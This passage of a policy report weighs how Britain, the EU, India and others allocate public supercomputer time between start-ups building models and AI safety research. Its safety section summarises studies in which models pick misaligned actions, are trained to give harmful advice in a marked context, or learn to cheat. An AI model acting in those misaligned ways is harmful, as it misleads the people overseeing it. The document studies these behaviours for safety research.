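| 10 | 4.8 million | 6.8 × 10^24 | Apertus 70B |
| 2 | 24 million | 3.4 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 1 | 48 million | 6.8 × 10^25 | A seventh of Grok 4 |

A government that gave one company all of Isambard-AI would have to turn away every other user, and the company would still train a model well below the frontier.

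There is still a good case for unequal shares. A biologist who gets half the compute hours she asked for can often run half the experiments and learn something from them, but a language model trained with a tenth of the planned compute may be worse than one anybody can download. So it makes sense for a program to give many small awards and a few large ones, but someone then has to choose who gets the large ones.

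### Britain's awards to start-ups

In Britain the Sovereign AI Fund makes that choice for start-ups. It works like a venture capital fund inside government, and it offers each company it selects up to 1 million GPU-hours. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* named the first six recipients in April 2026:

- Cosine, which makes AI systems that write code
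- Cursive, which is developing AI agents that learn from use
- Doubleword, which makes software for running models cheaply
- Odyssey, which builds "world models" that learn from images and sound as well as text
- Prima Mente, which trains models on biological data to study brain disease
- Twig Bio, which uses AI to design microbes for manufacturing

Underside's blog post about the announcement, *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), puts the six awards at over 3 million GPU-hours in total, or about 6 percent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

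Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* reports that, in return, five of the six (all except Twig Bio) gave the fund a right of first refusal, which lets it invest in a later funding round before others do. The government presents this as a way for the public to share in the value that its computers help create. The fund doesn't have to use this right, and it would have to pay for any shares it bought.

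### What Cosine can do with its award

Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours, according to IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). The company said this was worth millions of pounds. Renting that many hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million. That is still a lot for Cosine, which had raised $8 million from investors since its founding in 2022.

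Cosine is using the time to build Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives the planned size as 1 trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion would work on each token. At 40 percent utilisation, the award provides about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that is enough for

7 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 49.2 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^12 tokens,

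or 2.4 trillion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which is smaller, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training Lumen Sovereign from scratch on that much text would take about six times Cosine's award.

Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) describes enlarging a "known-good" mixture-of-experts model rather than starting from scratch. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Cosine intends to add experts to the existing model and continue its training. About a third of the computing time will go toward software engineering and the rest toward tasks such as testing computer security and investigating possible money laundering.

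This is a sensible use of a small award, but it is closer to adapting an existing model than to training a new one. It also leaves some doubt about what "fully sovereign" means. Cosine promises to do all the training in Britain, but it doesn't name the model it starts from. If another country's developer made that model, much of the computing behind Lumen Sovereign took place abroad.

Cosine may have less trouble finding customers than most start-ups. It has assembled a coalition that includes BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems to help design the model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each member signed a memorandum of understanding, which shows interest but is a much weaker commitment than an order. Alistair Pullen, Cosine's chief executive, told IT Brief UK that rival American coding products are "legally off the table" for many of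 its customers, because they work on classified systems. Success in that market would therefore be weak evidence that Cosine could compete at the frontier.

Members of the coalition were due to get early access in the last quarter of 2026, with a commercial launch in early 2027.

### Too many applicants and a larger share

In its first three months, Sovereign AI received applications for 1.4 times as many GPU-hours as Isambard-AI can supply in a year, so Bristol would have had to close the machine to all other users for 17 months to grant them all.

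The fund responded in June by doubling the computing available to its start-ups, but didn't say how much that was. In April the government expected to give out computing time worth "tens of millions of pounds" over the year. If that meant £20 million, it would buy 9 to 17 million GPU-hours at the same rental prices, or 18 to 36 percent of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. The true number of hours may well be lower, since the government could be valuing each hour at a higher price.

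Isambard-AI is already almost full, and Zenith is mainly for science. Unless the government buys more capacity, giving extra hours to the fund's companies will leave fewer for other users, including firms and academics who apply through UKRI's open routes.

Some start-ups now get several kinds of support from the state at once. In December, Wraight (2026) reported in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* that Doubleword, one of the first six recipients, had also won one of the first two contracts under the fund's £180 million procurement scheme. The government therefore supplies Doubleword with computing, may invest in the company and is its customer.

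Potential Sciences, which uses quantum chemistry to help design medicines, received investment and computing time together in November. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) describes these as part of an eight-figure funding round with several private investors. The company didn't have to prove itself on a public machine before investors would back it. With at least £10 million, it could have rented the largest amount of computing time the fund offers, which would cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

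### Europe's single winner

The EU has concentrated its compute awards further. Its first competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, divided most of its computing time among four start-ups. The second, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, had one winner. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February that the winner would get up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The model is supposed to outperform the best existing systems on "a range of relevant tasks".

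The entry rules favoured established companies. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a private company under EU control had to lead each bid, and applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. Universities could take part only as partners. Tilde, the clearest success of the first competition, had trained a model with 30 billion parameters, which was too small to qualify. A start-up that did what the first competition asked would therefore still need to find the computing power to train a model at least three times larger before it could enter the second.

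In June 2026 the European Commission selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*). Domyn, formerly iGenius, already had large models of its own, including one with 263 billion parameters and another with 355 billion (heise online, *400 Billion Parameter Model*).

### How much computing EUROPA gets

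EuroHPC JU announced a percentage instead of a number of GPU-hours, so the size of the award has to be estimated. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 add roughly 4,500 each, which makes about 37,500, and smaller machines bring the total to around 40,000. An award of 2.5 percent is then equal to about 1,000 H100s for a year. At 40 percent utilisation, this gives

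1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The award equals about 8.8 million H100-hours. That is nearly 18 times what Cosine received and about 14 times what each of the four main winners of the first competition would have received from an equal split. But it is about 2.5 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4, and 0.25 percent of the largest run that the fivefold trend implies for December 2026.

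The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. EuroHPC JU controls only part of the time on its machines (half in Leonardo's case). If the 2.5 percent applies only to that part, EUROPA may get closer to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Apertus 70B used. The words "up to" also leave room for a smaller award.

EUROPA can reach the required 400 billion parameters with this much compute if it uses a mixture-of-experts design, as the competition's rules encourage. If the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and the consortium trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the final run would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving 40 to 70 percent of the award for experiments. A model that used all 400 billion parameters for every token would need ten times as much compute, which is more than the award provides. The Commission describes 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the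 world's most advanced systems, but DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion in 2024, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's ability.

### Domyn's own supercomputer

Domyn may also have a much larger source of computing. Trabucchi reports in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that it is developing a supercomputer called Colosseum, with more than 115 exaflops of AI performance from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If that figure counts 20 petaflops per chip, as the figure for the US Energy Department's Solstice does, Colosseum would have about 5,750 chips, equal to around 14,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times Isambard-AI and 14 times EUROPA's public award.

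It is unclear how much of this machine exists. In 2025 NVIDIA wrote that Domyn was developing a model on its supercomputer, which suggests at least part of it was running. When Domyn (2026) announced the EU award a year later, it said it was still building "one of the largest AI Supercomputers in Regulated Industries" with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. Domyn mentioned only EuroHPC's machines as a source of computing for EUROPA, so it would be a mistake to count Colosseum's capacity as part of the project's.

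What the EU's award achieved depends on how much of Colosseum is running. If it is running at its advertised size, Domyn could do EUROPA's year of computing there in less than a month. The award would have added little to what Domyn could already do, though it may have persuaded Domyn to make the result open and to cover smaller languages. If most of Colosseum is still only planned, the award could be what makes EUROPA possible.

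### How India, South Korea and Germany choose

India's program combines wide access with very large awards to a few developers. Students, researchers, start-ups and public bodies can apply for subsidised time on privately owned chips. By late 2025 the program covered about 38,000 chips, and users paid an average of ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar.

In April 2025 India also chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national language model, and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the higher estimate for EUROPA and 36 times what Cosine received. In February 2026 Sarvam unveiled a 105-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch.

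Sarvam's promised share was a little over a tenth of the program's chips, so India could support one serious training project without turning most other users away. This was possible because the program had many chips, and because a government that rents chips can pay for more. Sarvam had already raised $41 million in 2023, so the program had not discovered an outsider. About a dozen developers eventually won support for building models, but a small company that only wants cheap chips gets far less than Sarvam did.

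In 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams to compete in building foundation models, and it drops the weakest at regular reviews.

Germany also plans to narrow the field in stages, but it offers money instead of time on a public machine. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* describes a two-year contest run by the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which hopes to create up to three new frontier labs. The agency tells applicants to look for a new technical approach instead of trying to catch up with OpenAI. The three winners could share up to €1 billion in further funding. An equal share would be less than the lower estimate of what Grok 4's final run cost, so the plan depends on someone finding a cheaper method.

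Choosing in stages reduces the risk of backing the wrong team, because the government can see what each team has built before it concentrates its support. It also delays the largest awards while frontier models keep improving.

### The case that these awards widen entry

Cosine is the best example for people who think these competitions help small firms enter frontier AI development. It had little money for an AI developer, applied through an open call, and won time on a machine it could not have built.

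The Sovereign AI Fund also looks for companies that don't need to outspend the leaders. In *Backing British AI Startups*, it lists foundation models among its priorities and asks for new designs and training methods that work without "hyperscaler budgets". If one of its companies found a much more efficient method, a million GPU-hours might be enough to demonstrate it and attract the money for a larger run.

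Competition also matters because a government that simply signs a contract with its favourite company learns little about the alternatives. Sovereign AI had to compare more than 200 applications, many from companies that officials would probably never have approached.

The weakness in this case is that the winners are often well placed already. Senior researchers from DeepMind founded Cursive. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which Hazell names as another early recipient. Such people can attract investors without public compute, as Mistral's founders did. The award may still speed up their work or keep it in Britain, but that is different from letting in a company that would otherwise have been shut out.

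### The case that they are selective industrial policy

British ministers have been fairly open about wanting to choose companies to back. When the government announced the first awards, Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, spoke of "supporting strategic national champions". The Sovereign AI Fund's *Offer Beyond Investment* says computing time is for "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". Its assessors consider technical quality and the need for computing, but also a company's relevance to British capability and whether it can grow.

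The fund's right to invest also creates a conflict of interest. If the fund buys shares in a company, it gains a financial reason to give that company more computing time, even when a rival has a better project. A research council that awards GPU-hours has no such interest. The fund could reduce this conflict by having people who are not involved in its investments decide who gets computing time.

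The policy could still be sound, because Britain may want a domestic supplier of coding models for its defence industry, and a fund that spread its compute hours evenly over 200 applicants would be unlikely to produce one. But Britain can't then count the same awards as a counterweight to champion-focused policy. On the available evidence, its awards are small-scale industrial policy, spread over more companies than usual. The EU's challenge picked a single champion, though its rules give other developers a share in the result.

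### Five ways to tell the difference

We can better distinguish a program that widens entry from one that backs champions by looking at how many recipients it has, what share of the compute the largest one holds, whether awards are renewed, whether recipients release their work openly, and what other research the awards displace.

| What to check | A sign of wider entry | Britain's Sovereign AI awards | EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
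|---|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | Several working on the same kind of model | Six at first, mostly in different fields | One |
| Share held by the largest | Small | At most 2 percent of Isambard-AI's year | Up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity |
| Renewal | Winners compete again with newcomers | Too early to know | Award lasts one year |
| Open release | Rivals can build on the model | Cosine will sell its model | Open weights and design required |
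| Research displaced | Little, or replaced with new capacity | About four average projects for Cosine's award | About 70 projects of the same size |

The number of recipients can be a misleading measure of competition, because a fund could support 50 companies and still have one national champion in each field. Britain's first six recipients are spread over coding, biology, manufacturing and other fields, so they mostly don't compete with one another. Only Cosine was plainly building a large language model for sale.

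Measured by share of capacity, neither program has handed its machines to a champion. The EuroHPC award leaves 97.5 percent of that program's capacity for other work. Such small shares are reassuring for scientists, but they also explain why neither award provides nearly enough computing for a frontier training run. If Britain or the EU decided to provide enough for one, the largest share would have to rise many times over, and the policy would be much harder to distinguish from champion backing.

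Renewal will probably be the most revealing of the five, and evidence should start to appear in 2027. A first award gives a company experience, a model to show and often a closer relationship with officials, all of which help it win the next one. The EU's requirement for previous work on very large models would strengthen that advantage if the Commission used it again, because EUROPA's members would meet it easily and most newcomers would not. To widen entry, a program could reserve part of each round for companies that had never won, or require past winners to show that they now raise most of their money privately.

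Open release partly makes up for having a single winner. Once EUROPA publishes its model, a start-up in Lisbon or Riga can adapt it without repeating the training. But without EUROPA's computing time or experience, the start-up would still begin well behind if it wanted to train the next model itself. Britain gives less support to open development. *London Tech Week 2026* (tenpolicyupdates, 2026) reports that the government set aside 160,000 GPU-hours for open-source developers, less than a third of what Cosine alone received.

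The loss to other research is the hardest to measure, because nobody records the experiments that researchers gave up. Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours could instead have provided 50 of the largest Gateway awards for first-time users. Whether that would have been a better use depends on what those users would have done and how good Lumen Sovereign turns out to be. Governments could at least publish how many hours each company receives and how many well-reviewed applications they turn down in the same period. Outsiders could then see which projects were competing for the same time.

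## Whether public compute should add frontier developers or serve safety research

The public compute hours that a company like Cosine receives could instead go to AI safety research, which studies how AI systems misbehave and how to prevent it. Which use is better depends partly on whether having more frontier developers would be good.

### The case for and against more frontier developers

People who want more frontier developers usually begin with the concentration of AI in a few large companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and their money pays for more compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the organisations with the compute also decide what gets built and tested. Public compute could help a newcomer get past the most expensive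 part of the loop. It could also give a country its own supplier, which looked more valuable after the US government briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that governments may lose track of what AI can do, because companies now run the leading supercomputers and often publish less about their research.

One argument against adding frontier developers is that a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to test less and release sooner, and each new rival adds to that pressure. In a game-theory model of such a race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Adding developers also means that more organizations hold dangerous capabilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if a single misaligned frontier system is enough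 to cause a catastrophe, the spread of such systems is alarming. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led allied project that would carry out most of the largest training runs, cutting the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power even further.

One more developer among several would probably change either risk only a little. Open release may matter more, because it gives any dangerous capability to everyone who downloads the model rather than to one more developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

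### Safety projects on the American machines

Safety was the main theme of NAIRR's first call for projects, in 2024. The NAIRR Pilot asked for work on making models more reliable, easier to interpret and harder to attack, and on checking that they meet safety guarantees. It considered healthcare, the environment and education only as secondary subjects. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety and deepfake detection among the subjects of the first awards. According to FedScoop, 27 of the 35 projects used NSF-funded machines and eight used the Energy Department's.

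The program has since broadened. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of five subject areas, along with cancer treatment, farming and power grids, manufacturing, and the environment. NSF gives no separate count of safety projects among its more than 800 projects, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety research's share has grown or shrunk.

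### Safety research on Isambard-AI

The British government included safety research in the terms of the grant that paid for the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to those terms, commits the university to supporting research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". It also lists the government's frontier AI taskforce, which later became AISI, among the public bodies the supercomputer should serve.

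The open competitions do not prioritise safety research. It is not one of the six priority fields for UKRI's largest awards. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a call for university and public-sector researchers, favoured fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence. A safety project could fit under fundamental research or AI for scientific discovery, but it would compete with all the other proposals in those areas.

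Safety researchers can also get public compute through AISI. It gave Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group in Cambridge, time on Isambard-AI for the experiments in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges support from AISI and computing time from Bristol. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project of AISI and EleutherAI, used the Isambard cluster for only part of its experiments and developed its data filters on chips donated by CoreWeave. These papers show that safety researchers use the machine, but not what share of its hours they get. Salmon's account of the official evaluation doesn't include how many of the 414 university projects concerned safety.

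The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers working on how to keep AI systems under human control. The project began with £15 million, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. AISI says grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government also announced up to £5 million of credits for Amazon's cloud. At market rental prices, those credits would buy at most 2 to 4 million GPU-hours, more than the largest single award on Isambard-AI.

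Unlike AIRR and NAIRR, the Alignment Project can pay salaries as well as provide computing. But Amazon owns the computers, so the government has arranged access to them without adding a public machine.

### How much compute safety research needs

Another Geodesic study shows what a fairly large safety experiment costs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model behaves worse because it has read so many stories about dangerous AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The models learned from similar text, except for what it said about AI systems. Each full training run covered 550 billion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes

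6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 550 × 10^9 ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The team reports about 20,000 H100-hours per run, which implies a normal utilisation of 32 percent. One of the four models reused most of an earlier training run, so the new training took a little over 60,000 hours. That is six times the largest Gateway award but less than a twentieth of the largest open access award. Cosine's 500,000 hours would have been enough for eight such studies.

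Tice and colleagues tested the models on thousands of short scenarios, each offering one acceptable and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data cut this to 31 percent. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, cut it to 9 percent. Many of those documents described situations like the ones in the test, which could have inflated the effect. But on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

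The experiment is good evidence that training text affects how a small model answers such questions, but much weaker evidence about a capable AI agent. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are well behind the frontier and can't use tools or carry out long tasks.

A group can also study a much larger model without training it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues started with an open Nvidia model of 120 billion parameters and trained it further on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially marked context. They then trained it to give harmful advice in that context. On a range of other tests outside that context, it gave misaligned answers 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a model that had not seen the documents.

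The extra documents and general instruction training came to about 860 million tokens. Even if every parameter were used for every token, training on them would take only about 430 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilisation. The full study took many more because the team repeated the training with different data and models. Memory is a bigger obstacle than time. Training a model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.9 terabytes here, which would fill the fast memory of 20 of Isambard-AI's chips. A shared machine is well suited to a university group that needs 20 linked chips for a few days.

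Some useful safety research needs even less compute. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports about 120 GPU-hours on a single workstation GPU for training models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### Which studies need the leading developers' models

Much of this work needs only research access, because open models let researchers change the training data, inspect the parameters and repeat one another's experiments. If open models remain only months behind closed ones, researchers can also study fairly recent capabilities without a new frontier developer.

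But the results may not carry over to other models. O'Brien and colleagues found that their method didn't work reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. A simpler method, telling the model during training that it was supposed to give harmful advice, did at least as well on most measures. A safety program should therefore fund repeat experiments at several model sizes, which is a good reason to offer some large awards.

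Extra GPU-hours don't help with other questions. Only a leading developer can let outsiders test its newest model before release, examine whether its training taught the model to cheat, or check whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

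Supporters of frontier entry can also make a safety argument. A government that paid for a new developer's training could insist that inspectors see everything, including the training data and failed experiments. The inspectors would learn a lot about how frontier models go wrong. But they still wouldn't know what was happening inside OpenAI or Anthropic, and a law requiring those companies to give access would cost far less than a new frontier developer.

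### Safety conditions on large awards

In return for millions of dollars of computing, a program could require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, protect the parameters from theft, or keep the most capable versions private. It could also allocate the computing hours in stages, as UKRI did for newcomers in its Innovator competition, and withhold the last stage until the developer passed a test.

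No major program appears to attach all three conditions. UKRI comes closest to a general safety requirement. It scores applicants on how they will manage ethical issues and expects them to check research partners for security risks, but its open access call doesn't require safety tests of a finished model or restrict its release. In the United States, the NAIRR task force recommended standards for responsible research, training on privacy and civil rights, and safeguards for legally protected data, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure*. Those measures protect people's information, but they wouldn't stop someone from training and releasing a dangerous model.

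Existing conditions mostly favor open release. NAIRR asks researchers to share their results, and the EU requires EUROPA to publish its model. But the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to test and secure models it classes as posing systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. EUROPA's final training run could easily stay below that threshold.

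For most awards today, a strict release rule would do more harm than good. The largest British open access award provides less compute than DeepSeek-V3's final training run used, and anyone can already download that model. Safety researchers also depend on open models, and Tice and colleagues released theirs so that others could study them.

The case for conditions is stronger for specialised models, because a small model can still be dangerous in one field. Twig Bio and Cosine were among the first companies to get computing time from Sovereign AI. Twig Bio uses AI to design microbes, and Cosine plans to train its model to test computer security. Conditions should therefore depend on a project's subject as well as its size. A program could also require safeguards that still work after a model is openly released. *Deep Ignorance* tested one such safeguard, filtering text about dangerous biology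 out of the training data, and found that the resulting models were much harder to retrain for harmful use.

AISI could carry out the tests, and the award contract could give it the right of access that it lacks with the leading companies.

### Would conditions drive applicants away?

The main objection is that start-ups value speed and will go elsewhere if a free award comes with months of paperwork. The University of Bristol's vice-chancellor, Evelyn Welch, instead promises entrepreneurs computing time "quickly and without challenge" in the university's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Safety tests also cost money, and a company with rich investors can avoid them by renting chips. The program might then lose its strongest applicants and keep only those with no alternative.

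Demand suggests that programs could ask more of applicants. Sovereign AI's applicants wanted more GPU-hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year, even though companies that win public computing must also meet subsidy rules. Most AIRR users also thought access was worth the effort, though their answers are weak evidence about people the process put off.

The conditions are best kept narrow. Someone who wants 10,000 hours to study medical scans shouldn't have to arrange a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer asking for a million hours to train a cybersecurity model can reasonably spend a few weeks on one, especially if the program publishes the requirements in advance and AISI does the testing for free. Some developers would still rent chips to avoid the test, and only a law that also covered private training could require them to take it.
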